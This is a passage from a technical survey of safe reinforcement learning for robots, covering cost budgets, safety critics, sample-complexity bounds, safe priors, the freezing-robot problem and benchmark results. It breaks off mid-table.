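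The methods described so far control expected cost, not the cost of each episode. A robot trained with them behaves the same way after its fifth contact as before its first, because its state doesn't include the number of contacts it has made.

*Saute RL* (2022) adds the remaining cost budget to the state the agent sees. Each episode starts with a fresh budget, and each cost reduces it. If the budget runs out, the agent receives an infinite penalty. A delivery robot trained this way can take the fast route while it has many allowed contacts left, and switch to the slow route or park when it has few.

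An infinite penalty outweighs any return, so the best policy never overspends if there is a certain way to avoid it. The limit then holds in every episode instead of on average. A policy that is still learning has no such guarantee, and software has to use a large finite penalty in place of an infinite one. The method also has a practical advantage. If training starts episodes with randomly chosen budgets, the agent learns one policy that works for a whole range of limits. (*Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) also changes the budget as training goes on.)

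When outcomes depend heavily on chance, though, there may be no policy that is certain to stay within the budget. Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, show how exact accounting fails in such cases. They propose instead that the agent may choose an action only if the action's cost plus the lowest expected cost achievable afterwards fits within the remaining budget.

Suppose the robot has a budget of 1 contact and is deciding whether to enter an alley. Half the time the alley is empty, and the robot can finish without contact. The other half it is crowded, and the robot will make 2 contacts even if it drives as carefully as possible. The expected cost is 1, so the rule permits the alley. But if the alley turns out to be crowded, the robot needs a budget of 2 but still has only 1, so the rule permits no action.

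The solution is to adjust the budget to the situation the robot happens to land in. Ignoring discounting, the new budget is the lowest expected cost from that situation, plus any slack the robot had before. Here the slack was 1 − 1 = 0, so the budget becomes 2 in the crowded alley and 0 in the empty one. The average is still 1, and the robot always has a permitted action. Brahmanage and Kumar proved that expected discounted cost then stays within the original limit, provided that limit was achievable. The method therefore no longer guarantees the limit in every episode, only on average. It may also exclude some policies that would have met the limit.

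The proof assumes that the agent knows the lowest achievable cost from every situation. In practice, the agent estimates this from recorded data. Because it learns from records, it causes no harm while it trains, but errors in the estimates can undermine the guarantee. Across three groups of standard tasks, 38 in total, average cost was 57%, 67% and 81% of the limit. Results varied a lot within tasks. On one task, the average was 79% of the limit with a standard deviation of 210%, so some evaluations must have been far above the limit.

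Brahmanage and Kumar also trained an agent on records of ships in the Singapore Strait. The agent succeeded on 88% of trips, compared with 73% for the best of three other methods. It came too close to other ships at a rate of 0.26, compared with 0.30 for the human crews and between 0.11 and 0.23 for the other methods, though the method at 0.11 never completed a trip.

Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, converts the remaining budget into a threshold for the next action:

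threshold = remaining budget / remaining steps.

One method limits the cost of each step to the remaining budget divided by the number of steps left. If the policy proposes an action with a predicted cost above this threshold, a filter replaces it with a safer one. With a budget of 3 for 100 steps, the threshold starts at 0.03. If some actions cost more than predicted and the agent has used 1 after 20 steps, the threshold falls to 2/80 = 0.025. The filter lowers it further in dense or quickly changing traffic. If the filter predicts costs correctly and an action within the threshold is always available, the total can't exceed the budget in any episode, however badly the policy was trained. On a motorway, a car boxed in by another driver may have no such action.

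The rule also needs a cost that varies by degrees, such as closeness to other vehicles. If each contact costs 1, a threshold of 0.03 forbids every risk of contact the filter can foresee. The robot then cannot use its allowance until the last few steps. With 3 contacts still allowed and 2 steps left, for example, the threshold rises to 1.5, which permits a contact.

In four simulated driving environments, the filter reduced the average collision rate from 8.2% to 0.7%. Tomashevskiy compared the same trained policy with and without the filter, so the result is good evidence for filtering actions. It doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the budget, since a filter with a fixed threshold might have done nearly as well.

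### A limit on average loss over time

All the methods above need either a training phase or a reliable prediction of cost. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, start from a system that is already in use and has predictions of unknown quality. The system has a dial λ that makes its decisions more cautious. After each decision it observes a loss between 0 and 1 and updates the dial:

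λ ← λ + η(loss − α),

where α is the acceptable average loss. (Lekeufack and colleagues mostly write the rule with the opposite sign, so that a higher λ means bolder decisions.) This is almost the multiplier update again, with realised loss in place of expected cost, and the proof uses the same algebra. After T decisions,

average loss = α + (final λ − initial λ)/(ηT).

The average therefore approaches α or something lower, as long as λ can't grow without bound. To rule that out, Lekeufack and colleagues assume that the system is "eventually safe". There must be some setting λ_safe such that, if the dial stays at or above it for K steps, the average loss over those steps is at most α, whatever happens in the world. λ can then never rise more than Kη above λ_safe, and

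average loss ≤ α + [(λ_safe − initial λ)/η + K]/T.

For example, with α = 0.05, λ_safe = 1, an initial λ of 0, η = 0.1 and K = 10, the bound is 0.05 + 20/T, which is 0.25 after 100 decisions and 0.07 after 1,000. The guarantee is therefore weak early on, but it needs no assumption about how people behave or how good the predictions are. It does assume that a safe enough setting exists, which is a substantial assumption because people may walk into a robot even when it has stopped.

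With α = 0, the dial can never move back towards bolder behaviour, just as the multiplier can never fall when the limit is zero. The formula then caps total loss for all time, at 20 in this example. That guarantee could be useful for minor harm such as scratches, but hardly for injuries.

Lekeufack and colleagues tested the rule with a simulated robot crossing a busy area in a recorded video of pedestrians. The planner balanced progress towards the goal against distance from people, with λ as the weight on distance. The aim was to keep an average distance of at least 2 metres from the nearest person.

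| Planner | Time to reach the goal | Collision |
|---|---|---|
| No weight on distance | 8.6 s | yes |
| Adjusted weight, η = 50 | 20.0 s | yes |
| Adjusted weight, η = 100 to 1,000 | 16.2 to 17.4 s | no |
| Avoids regions where people may be | 24.7 to 27.2 s | yes |
| Fixed, very cautious weight | never | no |

The planner in the fourth row enlarged the regions it avoided whenever a prediction was wrong, even if the person was far away, so these regions often blocked its path. The adjusted weight responded only to people who came close. But even in the runs without a collision, the robot was within 2 metres of someone more than a tenth of the time, because the target was an average. The test also used only one scene, and the pedestrians were recorded, so they couldn't react to the robot.

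In another simulation, a robot picked items off a conveyor belt. A faster belt brought more items but also more failed grasps. The rule adjusted the speed to keep failures at or below 5%, and the average failure rate over 1,000 runs stayed in that range. The robot did as well as one given the correct speed.

Unlike the multiplier update, this rule lets λ fall below zero. This can happen when the robot keeps well away from people for a long time, and the planner then earns a reward for approaching them, like the delivery robot that had to make exactly 3 contacts. A designer can add a floor at zero without losing the bound, because the floor only makes the robot more cautious.

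Suppose that the delivery robot makes 6 contacts in one block of trips and none in the next. With a budget of 3 in its state, or with action thresholds, the first block is a failure. Under a limit on expected cost, it may simply be bad luck. Under a limit on average loss over time, the second block makes up for it. A company that wants to promise something about its robots therefore has to check what the algorithm holds at the limit, and from when:

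| Method | What stays within the limit | When | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier, with or without PID control | expected cost | at convergence | λ and the policy settling down |
| CPO | expected cost, plus an error term | after each update in training | an allowed step existing, and small steps |
| Budget in the state | cost of every episode | once the policy is optimal | a certain way to stay within budget |
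| Budget adjusted for luck | expected cost | in use, after learning from records | correct estimates of the lowest achievable cost |
| Action thresholds | cost of every episode | whenever the filter is on | correct cost predictions and a safe alternative |
| Conformal Decision Theory | average loss over time | in the long run | a setting that is cautious enough |

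## Whether learning needs an allowance for harm

Suppose the delivery robot comes to an alley it has never used. The alley may be an empty shortcut, or people may keep stepping into it from doorways, and the robot can't tell which until it goes in. If it never enters, it may miss a good shortcut, but entering even once risks bumping into someone. So unless the robot has information from somewhere other than its own trials, no learning method can guarantee both that it will never bump into anyone and that it will find the best route.

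Researchers mostly accept that an agent needs some allowance for harm while it learns. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) says that an agent must fail a few times if its only information about danger is a signal that it has failed. This is slightly too strong, since an agent might avoid failure by luck or by staying still. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) makes the more careful claim that nobody can certify any policy as safe without prior knowledge. Researchers have not settled how much harm an agent has to cause while it learns, or how much of that harm outside knowledge can prevent.

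### Counting harm during training

A limit on J_C applies to a single policy, but an agent goes through thousands of policies during training. Ray and colleagues measure the harm done in training by the cost rate, which is the total cost accumulated divided by the number of steps. Their limit of 25 per 1,000-step episode corresponds to a cost rate of 0.025.

Suppose an agent trains for 10,000 such episodes, with an average cost per episode of 100 in the first 1,000 and 25 in the rest. The finished policy meets the limit, but the total cost of training is 325,000 over 10 million steps. The cost rate is therefore 0.0325, which is 30% above the matching rate.

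The cost rate can also be misleading. If the same agent trains for another 10,000 episodes at an average cost of 20, its cost rate falls to about 0.026, even though its total cost rises to 525,000. Cost rates are therefore comparable only between runs of similar length, and the total is a better measure of injuries.

Harm during training can sometimes prevent more harm later. The 1,000 bad episodes added 75,000 to the total cost. If what the agent learned in them later reduced its cost per episode from 25 to 20, that reduction would offset the added cost after 15,000 episodes of use. This is a good argument for an allowance when the harm is wear or scratches. It is much weaker for injuries, because the people who benefit later are not the ones the robot hit while learning.

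### Starting with a small budget

A simple way to reduce the cost rate is to start training with a stricter limit than the finished policy has to meet. The Simmer algorithms in *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* do this for agents that track their remaining cost budget. In the Safety Gym experiments, the budget for each episode rose from 10 to 25 in steps of 5 during training. The idea came from the observation that agents with small budgets had smaller bursts of cost early in training, perhaps because they quickly learned which actions were extremely unsafe.

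A fixed schedule can't respond when training goes badly, so Simmer has two ways to adjust the budget. One is a feedback controller like those Stooke and colleagues used for the multiplier. The other uses Q-learning to decide whether to raise the budget a step, lower it or leave it unchanged. For example, if recent cost is well above the budget, lowering the budget earns 2 points, while raising it or leaving it unchanged loses 1.

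In Safety Gym, combining Simmer with a PID-controlled multiplier gave about the same return as the PID controller alone, and a lower cost rate than any of the other methods. Part of this reduction comes from Simmer's lower average budget. If an agent spends a quarter of its training at each of the four budgets and meets each one exactly, its average cost is 17.5 and its cost rate is 0.0175, compared with 0.025 for an agent that always has a budget of 25.

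The agent learns more slowly because it is in effect learning a series of policies. Simmer also assumes that the agent can do the task at every budget on the schedule, so the budget can't start at zero if the task always incurs some cost. A smaller starting budget reduces the initial burst of violations but doesn't eliminate it. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* describes this burst as inevitable, without further assumptions, for an agent that has no model of its environment.

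### Overestimating the danger

Bharadhwaj and colleagues tried to make the agent more careful about each action. They considered catastrophic failures, such as a walking robot falling over. A failure has a cost of 1 and ends the episode, so J_C is the probability of failing in an episode and the limit d is the highest probability allowed.

Their agent has a safety critic, a neural network that predicts the probability of failure after a given action in a given state. An ordinary critic could easily be too optimistic about actions the agent has hardly tried. The conservative critic learns by minimising

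½(prediction − target)² + α(average prediction for recorded actions − average prediction for the policy's current choices),

averaged over the recorded data. The target combines what happened next with the critic's own prediction for the following state. The second part pushes predictions up for the actions that the policy now favours and down for those already in the records. If the policy keeps doing what it did before, the two pushes roughly cancel. If it starts to favour something new, the predicted danger goes up. The weight α controls by how much.

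The agent then uses the critic as a filter:

1. It draws an action from its policy.
2. If the predicted probability of failure is at or below a threshold, it takes the action.
3. Otherwise it draws again, up to 100 times. If no action passes, it takes the one with the lowest predicted danger.

The threshold is (1 − γ)(d − recent failure rate), where γ is the discount factor and d is the limit. With γ = 0.99, a limit of 0.03 and a recent failure rate of 0.01, the threshold is 0.0002. If the recent failure rate rises above 0.03, the threshold becomes negative and no action can pass. The agent then takes whichever sampled action looks safest and ignores the task until failures become rarer.

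The agent also keeps each new policy close to the old one, as CPO does, and the resulting bound extends CPO's. With high probability, after every update,

J_C ≤ d + (sampling error) − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ) γε/(1 − γ)².

The sampling error comes from estimating the old policy's failure rate from a limited number of episodes. The last term is the error term from CPO's bound. The new term, Δ, is the average amount by which the critic overestimates the danger of an action relative to the policy's usual behaviour. A larger Δ lowers the bound, so the guarantee is stronger when the critic overestimates danger more.

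However, CPO's error term was about 140 in the earlier example with γ = 0.99. Cancelling it would require an exaggeration Δ of 1.4, which is enormous on a scale where certain failure counts as 1. The theorem is more useful for explaining why overestimation helps than for giving a numerical guarantee of safety.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues also bounded how far the return can fall short of the best possible after T updates:

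shortfall ≤ log(number of actions)/(ηT) + 1/((1 − γ)²T) + K(λ_0 + … + λ_{T−1})/(ηT),

where η is the learning rate and λ_t is the multiplier at update t. The safety constraint adds only the third term. K is larger when the limit is stricter, so the guaranteed rate of learning is slower. The first two terms shrink as training goes on, but the third does so only if the multiplier dies away. If the limit stays binding, the multiplier settles at a positive value and this term stops shrinking, so the bound no longer shows that the agent reaches the best return.

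Under a third theorem, total failures over T steps grow roughly as √T if the limit shrinks in proportion to 1/√t, where t is the number of steps so far. Training for a hundred times as long then causes about ten times as many failures. This schedule tightens the limit to make failures ever rarer over a long run, whereas Simmer is meant to reduce the initial burst of failures by starting with a tighter limit and then relaxing it to a fixed level.

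In simulation, the conservative critic reduced the rate of catastrophic failures by up to 50% compared with earlier methods, with similar or better task rewards. The tasks included steering around traps, pushing a block without toppling it and walking on four legs. CPO also got close to zero failures, but much later in training than the conservative critic. Stricter limits led to fewer failures and slower learning, as expected from the theory.

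Even with a limit of zero, quite a few failures occurred early on because the critic had not yet learned what was dangerous. Average failures fell below the chosen limit only after about 500 episodes. For the walking task, Bharadhwaj and colleagues started every method from a controller that could already keep the robot standing, so even the hardest test relied on some prior knowledge.

### Being cautious where the critic is unsure

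A critic that exaggerates danger everywhere can make it hard for the policy to learn anything. The policy improves by following slopes in the critic's predictions towards actions it rates as safer. If every action looks about equally dangerous, these slopes carry little information. *Safe But Not Sorry* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with the Uncertain Safety Critic, which varies the amount of caution from one recorded action to the next.

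The method calculates an uncertainty score u for each action in a batch of data, based on how strongly the critic's prediction depends on that example rather than on the others. If 100 actions in the batch affect the critic's parameters in the same way, each scores about 0.01, because the other 99 would support nearly the same prediction without it. An action unlike any other scores close to 1. The weight on caution is log(1 + u), doubled if the predicted cost is above the batch average. A common action therefore gets a weight of about 0.01, and a unique one with a high predicted cost gets about 1.4.

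The weighted term raises the predicted cost of a recorded action relative to random alternatives, so the critic overestimates cost most for high-cost actions that the agent has rarely tried. The method then gives each of the most uncertain examples an artificial cost, interpolated from similar examples for which the critic's predictions are more certain. Without this step, costs were higher on all six test tasks.

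The table shows average return and cost per episode.

| Task | Limit | No safety critic | Conservative critic | Uncertain Safety Critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car to a goal | 1 | 6.57, 1.05 | 6.56, 1.03 | 6.55, 0.96 |
| Car to a goal, more hazards | 5 | 8.74, 5.36 | 8.65, 5.28 | 8.84, 5.05 |
| Car to a button | 5 | 6.20, 9.50 | 5.48, 5.57 | 6.38, 6.01 |
| Car to a button, more hazards | 5 | 7.51, 10.30 | 6.45, 6.49 | 7.69, 6.32 |
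| Robot arm reaching | 5 | −4.36, 8.19 | −1.53, 3.91 | 3.92, 3.20 |
| Running with a speed limit | 0.1 | 5.71, 21.82 | 4.13, 2.71 | 3.76, 0.20 |

Compared with the conservative critic, the new one had a lower cost on five of the six tasks and a higher return on four. But its average cost was still above the limit on four tasks, and results varied a lot between episodes or runs. Bethell and colleagues' main figure, a reduction in violations of about 40%, matches the result on the first button task when the new critic is compared with an agent that has no safety critic. On that task, an ordinary safety critic, with no deliberate exaggeration, had a slightly lower cost than the new critic (5.96 compared with 6.01) but also a lower return (5.12 compared with 6.38).

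Bethell and colleagues also compared the critics' predictions with the true costs on the harder goal task. The error in the slopes of the predictions was 1.95 for the conservative critic, 0.58 for the ordinary one and 0.10 for the new one. The conservative critic most accurately captured the contrast between safe and unsafe areas, but its slopes were a poor guide to steering between them. This supports the idea that some of the slow learning under strict safety comes from indiscriminate caution, which better estimates can reduce.

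### The data needed to rule out violations

The experiments leave open whether a cleverer algorithm could learn just as fast without any allowance. Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, answered a related question about the finished policy. They compared two standards:

- **Relaxed feasibility:** the policy's return is within ε of the best return under the limit, and its cost may exceed the limit by up to ε.
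- **Strict feasibility:** the return is equally good, but the cost may not exceed the limit at all.

For a problem with S states and A actions, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the number of samples needed is

relaxed: SA/((1 − γ)³ε²), and strict: SA/((1 − γ)⁵ζ²ε²).

Here ζ is the slack, the gap between the limit and the lowest cost that any policy can achieve. (Vaswani and colleagues write the constraint as a minimum on a second reward, but the mathematics is the same.)

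Under the relaxed standard, which allows small violations, learning takes almost no more data than it would with no constraint. The strict standard, which allows none, multiplies the data by 1/((1 − γ)ζ)², where ζ is the slack. If each step's cost is at most 1, the largest possible discounted cost is 1/(1 − γ), so (1 − γ)ζ is the slack as a fraction of that maximum. Learning takes 100 times as much data when this fraction is 10%, and 10,000 times as much when it is 1%. Vaswani and colleagues proved that no algorithm can do fundamentally better on the hardest problems.

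The agent needs the extra data because it can only estimate its cost. To be confident of meeting the limit d, it has to aim for d − Δ, where the margin Δ covers the possible error. For the delivery robot, a margin of 0.1 contacts reduces the return by 0.1 units at d = 3, but by 0.6 units at d = 0.5, where there is less slack. In general, the loss of return is at most about Δ/((1 − γ)ζ). To keep this loss below ε, the agent must estimate its cost to within about ε(1 − γ)ζ instead of ε. Halving an error takes four times as much data, which is why the factor is squared.

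A designer can avoid collecting most of the extra data by accepting a weaker guarantee on return. If the agent learns under the relaxed standard with a limit of d − ε, its cost is at most d, so it meets the original limit with the smaller amount of data, provided that the slack is at least ε. The guarantee on return is weaker because it now compares the agent with the best policy under d − ε. For the delivery robot with d = 3 and ε = 0.1, this loses at most another 0.1 units of return. The extra data therefore secure only the last bit of return close to the limit, which may not matter much unless the slack is very small.

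A limit of zero leaves no slack, because cost can't be negative. The strict bound is then infinite, so it guarantees nothing. Some tasks are much easier than the worst case, so an agent may still learn a policy with zero cost, but this theory gives no estimate of how long that will take.

None of this requires anyone to get hurt during training, because Vaswani and colleagues assume a simulator that can produce the outcome of any action in any state. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) extended the results to an agent that has to gather its data by acting, one episode after another. With H steps per episode, the agent needs about SAH³/ε² episodes under the relaxed standard and SAH⁵/(ζ²ε²) under the strict one, which is (H/ζ)² times as many. For episodes of 1,000 steps and a lowest possible cost of zero, that factor is 1,600 with a limit of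 25 and 40,000 with a limit of 5. These bounds are for problems with a finite list of states and don't predict training times for neural networks. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) has a bound with the same 1/ζ² factor for tasks that go on indefinitely.

Even in Liu and colleagues' version, strict feasibility applies only to the policy the agent returns at the end. That policy is a random mixture of all the policies used in training, so it can meet the limit even if some of them exceeded it, as long as others were far enough below. The algorithm learns nearly as fast as the theory allows, but it takes risks when it explores, because it treats unfamiliar actions as less harmful than its data suggest, the opposite of what a conservative critic does.

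### Starting from a policy that is already safe

An agent can avoid much of the early harm if it starts with a policy known to be safe, even if that policy is bad at the task. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) uses such a policy, called the prior, as a fallback. Before each action, the agent adds the cost so far in the episode to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking that action and then following the prior. If the total is below the limit, it takes the action. Otherwise it does what the prior would do.

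Suppose the limit is 3 contacts, the prior is the slow route, and the robot has made 1 contact when it reaches the alley. Its model predicts 0.8 further contacts if it enters the alley and then returns to the slow route. This prediction is uncertain, so the robot adds 1.5. The total is 3.3, which is over the limit, so the robot stays out. After it has learned more about how people move nearby, the uncertainty term falls to 0.9. The total is then 2.7, so the robot goes in.

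The agent learns new policies inside its learned model, where mistakes do no harm. An imagined episode ends as soon as the prior would have to take over, and the agent receives as reward a cautious estimate of what the prior would get from there. The agent therefore gets more reward by finding behaviour that is better than the prior's and doesn't require the prior to take over. It also gets a bonus for visiting situations where the model's predictions are uncertain, since data from them will let it deviate from the prior more often.

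Wendl and colleagues proved that, with high probability, expected cost stays within the limit in every training episode, while the average shortfall in return shrinks towards zero. The proof assumes that the prior is safe under every model the agent considers plausible, that the true environment is among those models, and that the environment responds smoothly to actions, with known bounds on how abruptly it can change. The guarantee covers only expected cost, so the actual cost of an episode can still exceed the limit.

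This comes close to learning without an allowance for harm, but it doesn't work with a limit of zero. The estimated total can never be below zero, so the agent would follow the prior forever. The agent needs an allowance for predicted risk, although much of that risk may never lead to harm. If no injury is acceptable, a designer could apply the limit to near misses instead, such as passing within half a metre of someone. The robot would then use up an allowance of near misses while it learned. Whether this also prevented injuries would depend on how often near misses lead to them.

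In tests on five simulated tasks, the agent first trained its prior in an environment with different physics. It then stayed within the limit throughout training on all five tasks, and did at least as well as any other method that also stayed within it. Wendl and colleagues also used a prior from a simulator to train a small remote-controlled race car to reach a goal behind three tyres. In five separate runs, the car satisfied the constraint throughout training and by the end earned about twice as much reward as the prior. These agents used neural networks to estimate uncertainty, so the proof's assumptions may not hold exactly, and the experimental results are better evidence for the method than the theorem is.

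The prior can come from a simulator or from recorded data. In a simulator the agent can crash without causing harm, but the guarantee depends on an estimate of how far the simulator may differ from reality. If that estimate is too optimistic, the guarantee no longer holds. Recorded data avoid this problem, but collecting them may have caused harm. For one simulated test, Wendl and colleagues trained the prior on 2 million recorded steps. Gathering that many steps with a physical robot would itself raise the question of how to explore safely.

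Vignola and colleagues use prior knowledge differently. Their agent starts with a rough model of its environment and a bound on how wrong the model can be. It draws many versions of the environment that fit this knowledge and accepts only policies that meet a slightly tightened limit in all of them. It then picks the one with the highest predicted return that would also visit enough unfamiliar situations in each training episode. When no policy meets both requirements, it stops exploring and keeps the best acceptable policy. At least one policy must be safe from the start, with some margin below the limit, so this method can't begin from a limit of zero either.

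The safety proof holds only if at least one of the sampled versions of the environment is close to the real one, and the number of samples this takes grows exponentially with the number of state variables. For one plausible set of values in the formula, 95% confidence takes about 66,000 samples with 4 variables and more than 10⁴⁹ with 45. Vignola and colleagues needed far fewer in practice on two simulated balancing tasks, where their agent met the limit in every training episode and achieved nearly the best possible return. When they enforced the limit only in the average version of the environment, the agent broke it on both tasks.

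They also trained a race car, starting from recorded drives, and measured cost as the energy it lost in collisions with tyres. In three runs, the car improved on its starting policy and stayed within the limit. The two research teams share several members and used similar cars, so independent tests on other machines would strengthen the evidence considerably.

Vignola and colleagues' theorem guarantees a nearly optimal policy only among those that the agent can reach from its starting policies through a continuous series of safe ones, so a careful learner can miss a better policy elsewhere. Suppose the delivery robot passes a market stall on the left and changes its steering a little at a time. To find out whether passing on the right is better, it would have to try policies that drive into the stall. It will keep to the left, even if the right is faster and just as safe, unless someone also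 gives it a safe starting policy that passes on the right.

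## What strict limits cost in completed tasks

A robot that never learns it could pass the stall on the right loses a little time, but other robots under strict limits hardly do their task at all. Some of this loss is necessary for safety. But a robot can also stop because it wrongly predicts danger, or because its training got stuck on a policy that is safe but useless.

### The freezing robot

*Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes an extreme case of over-caution, the "freezing robot" problem. Once a crowd is dense enough, the planner (the program that chooses the robot's path) rates every path forward as unsafe. The robot then stops or makes needless detours, although a safe path usually exists.

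A typical planner predicts each person's path separately, perhaps by assuming that people keep their current speed and direction apart from random changes. Those changes add up, so the area where a person might be grows the further ahead the planner looks. Suppose each second adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres to a person's predicted position. The total error then has a standard deviation of 1 metre after four seconds and 1.5 metres after nine. A planner that stays two standard deviations away from everyone must avoid a circle with a radius of 2 metres around each person's predicted position four seconds ahead. If two people are 4 metres apart, their circles touch and the planner can't go between them. In a busy room, every gap closes this way within a few seconds.

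The obvious remedy is to predict people more accurately, and several research groups had tried this or had simply capped the uncertainty. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, showed that even perfect predictions don't solve the problem. The planner looks for the robot path f_R with the lowest expected cost,

E[c(f_R, f_1, …, f_n)],

where f_1 to f_n are the paths of the n people and c combines the length of the robot's path with penalties for collisions. If the planner knows the people's paths exactly, the expectation drops out and it only has to minimise c(f_R, f_1, …, f_n). But as more people cross the same floor, their paths fill it up, and even the best path left over is long or ends in a collision. Uncertainty makes this worse, but it isn't the root cause. For example, three friends walking side by side down a corridor leave no gap, however well the robot predicts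 their steps. They would probably move over for it, but the planner treats their paths as fixed.

Trautman therefore modelled the robot and the people together. The probability of a combination of paths is proportional to the product of each path's own probability and an interaction term. For every pair of walkers at every moment, the interaction term includes a factor

1 − α exp(−distance²/(2h²)),

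where h is about the closest that two pedestrians come when they pass each other and α is between 0.9 and 0.99. With α = 0.99, this factor is 0.01 if two paths meet, 0.40 if they are h apart and 0.99 if they are 3h apart. Combinations in which anyone collides are therefore very unlikely. In the most probable combination, everybody bends their path a little, including the robot. The robot starts along its own part of that combination and plans again as new observations come in. If someone doesn't make room, the observations soon outweigh the assumption that they will, and the robot goes around them. Trautman considered a simpler model in which everybody gives way to the robot, but rejected it because the robot would become aggressive and possibly dangerous.

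The tests consisted of 488 runs in a dining hall at the California Institute of Technology during busy periods. At densities near one person per square metre, the fullest version of the model did about as well as people steering the robot by remote control. A planner with no model of cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the fullest version. In one run the robot hit a wall while trying to get out of people's way. The extra caution made the robot less safe as well as less useful.

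An engineer could also have got the robot moving by letting it accept a higher risk of collision, but the delivery robot shows why this is a poor substitute for a better model. Suppose the delivery robot's model assumes that nobody steps aside, so it predicts 4 contacts on the slow route and 10 on the fast one, when the true numbers are 1 and 5. Under a limit of 3, the robot takes the slow route on three quarters of its trips and stays parked for the rest. It earns 4.5 instead of 8 and averages 0.75 contacts, well below the limit.

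Raising the limit to 7 would restore the even mix of routes and the return of 8, but the robot would then make 7 contacts in a square where people don't step aside. Correcting the model gives the same return in the first square and still holds contacts to 3 in the second.

### The 2019 baseline

Safety Gym provided the first broad measurements of how much a limit reduces performance in learned tasks. Ray and colleagues tested three constrained algorithms on 18 tasks, all with d = 25. PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian use a multiplier, and the third algorithm was CPO. Three simulated robots (a simple one that slides and turns, a wheeled car and a four-legged walker) had to reach goals, press buttons or push a box, each with two densities of hazards.

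The scores are relative to PPO with no constraint. "Excess cost" is the amount by which the average cost exceeds 25.

| Algorithm | Return, all tasks | Excess cost, all tasks | Return, four-legged robot | Excess cost, four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.240 | 0.026 | 0.000 | 0.021 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.054 | 0.019 |
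| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.552 | 1.065 |

PPO-Lagrangian removed 97% of the excess cost but lost 76% of the return. It kept 35.4% of the return on the tasks with fewer hazards and 12.6% on the others, as one would expect if hazards get in the way of the task. CPO kept much more of the return, but mostly by exceeding the limit, so its result doesn't show that an agent can stay within a limit and lose little return.

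The limit accounts for only part of the 76%. On the six tasks with the simplest robot, both multiplier methods came close to the limit, but TRPO-Lagrangian kept 0.565 of the unconstrained return and PPO-Lagrangian only 0.348. The tasks and the limit were the same, so much of PPO-Lagrangian's loss there came from the algorithm.

The four-legged robot is a clearer case. Without a constraint it learned to walk and earned high returns, but with a multiplier it earned almost nothing. With CPO it earned about half the unconstrained return and had a slightly higher excess cost, so performance fell without any gain in safety. Ray and colleagues concluded that the constrained algorithms had trouble learning to walk safely, although these algorithms did better with robots that didn't need to learn to walk. They tuned the algorithms by hand, ran each task only three times, and warned against treating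 the results as the best these methods could do.

### Asking for part of the possible safety gain

Wagner and colleagues designed SB-TRPO for limits of zero, where they think agents are especially likely to get stuck. In a navigation task, CPO's recovery steps often take the robot to an empty corner, far from the goal. The robot can't earn any return from there without risking some contact while it relearns how to approach the goal, and CPO's rule doesn't allow that risk.

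At each update, SB-TRPO calculates the largest reduction in cost available within the trust region and requires only a fixed fraction β of it. It then looks for the policy with the highest return among those that achieve this smaller reduction. The main experiments used β = 0.75. Setting β = 1 gives CPO's behaviour at a zero limit.

Suppose the delivery robot takes the fast route on all 100 trips, and each update can change its choice on at most 10 of them. Parking on those 10 trips would remove 0.5 contacts, the largest reduction available, and lower the return by 1. With β = 0.75, the update only has to remove 0.375 contacts. Because the robot chooses at random, it can do this by moving an average of about 9.4 trips to the slow route, which lowers the return by only 0.375. After enough such updates, it takes the slow route on every trip.

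The slow route still has a cost of 1, so later updates move trips from it to parking, and the robot ends up parked because no other policy has zero cost. The idealised version of SB-TRPO never raises cost, so it couldn't get a robot out of a policy that is safe but completes no tasks either. Its advantage is that it moves towards such a policy more gradually, which gives the agent a better chance of finding one that is both safe and useful, if one exists, while cost is still falling.

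The exact calculation is too difficult for a neural network, so the practical algorithm approximates it:

1. It runs the current policy and estimates how small changes would affect return and cost.
2. It finds the step that raises return the most and the step that lowers cost the most, each within the trust region.
3. It blends the two steps, with the smallest weight on the cost step that still achieves a fraction β of the best cost reduction.
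4. It shortens the blended step, if necessary, until the new policy is inside the trust region and its estimated cost is no higher than before.

Suppose the cost step lowers cost by 4 and return by 0.6, while the return step raises return by 6 and cost by 2. With β = 0.75, the blend has to lower cost by 3. If μ is the weight on the cost step, then 4μ − 2(1 − μ) = 3, so μ = 5/6. The return rises by 6 × 1/6 − 0.6 × 5/6 = 0.5. With β = 1, the agent would take only the cost step, and its return would fall by 0.6.

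Wagner and colleagues proved that a small enough step of this kind always lowers cost if any small change can. It also doesn't lower return if the cost step alone wouldn't. The proof assumes exact estimates of these effects, which no agent has in practice. Wagner and colleagues also measured the angle between each update and the direction that raises return fastest. For CPO, the angle was mostly around 90 degrees or more, so most of its updates left return about the same or lowered it. On a task where a car drives in circles, the angle for SB-TRPO was mostly between 60 and 70 degrees.

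### Eleven other methods at a limit of zero

Wagner and colleagues compared SB-TRPO with 11 other algorithms on eight tasks. Six were navigation tasks with the highest density of hazards, and two required a robot to move without exceeding a speed limit. All 11 had a limit of zero, and every method trained for 20 million steps in each of five runs.

One measure was the share of episodes with no violation. Another was the "safe reward", the average return when every episode with a violation counts as zero. If a robot earns 3 in each of ten episodes but touches a hazard in four of them, its average return is 3 and its safe reward is 1.8.

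These are the results for some of the methods on Point Goal, where the simplest robot has to reach a series of goals without entering danger zones or touching vases. FOCOPS and C3PO are two other algorithms for constrained problems.

| Method | Violation-free episodes | Safe reward | Average return | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOCOPS | 34% | 2.2 | 6.5 | 88 |
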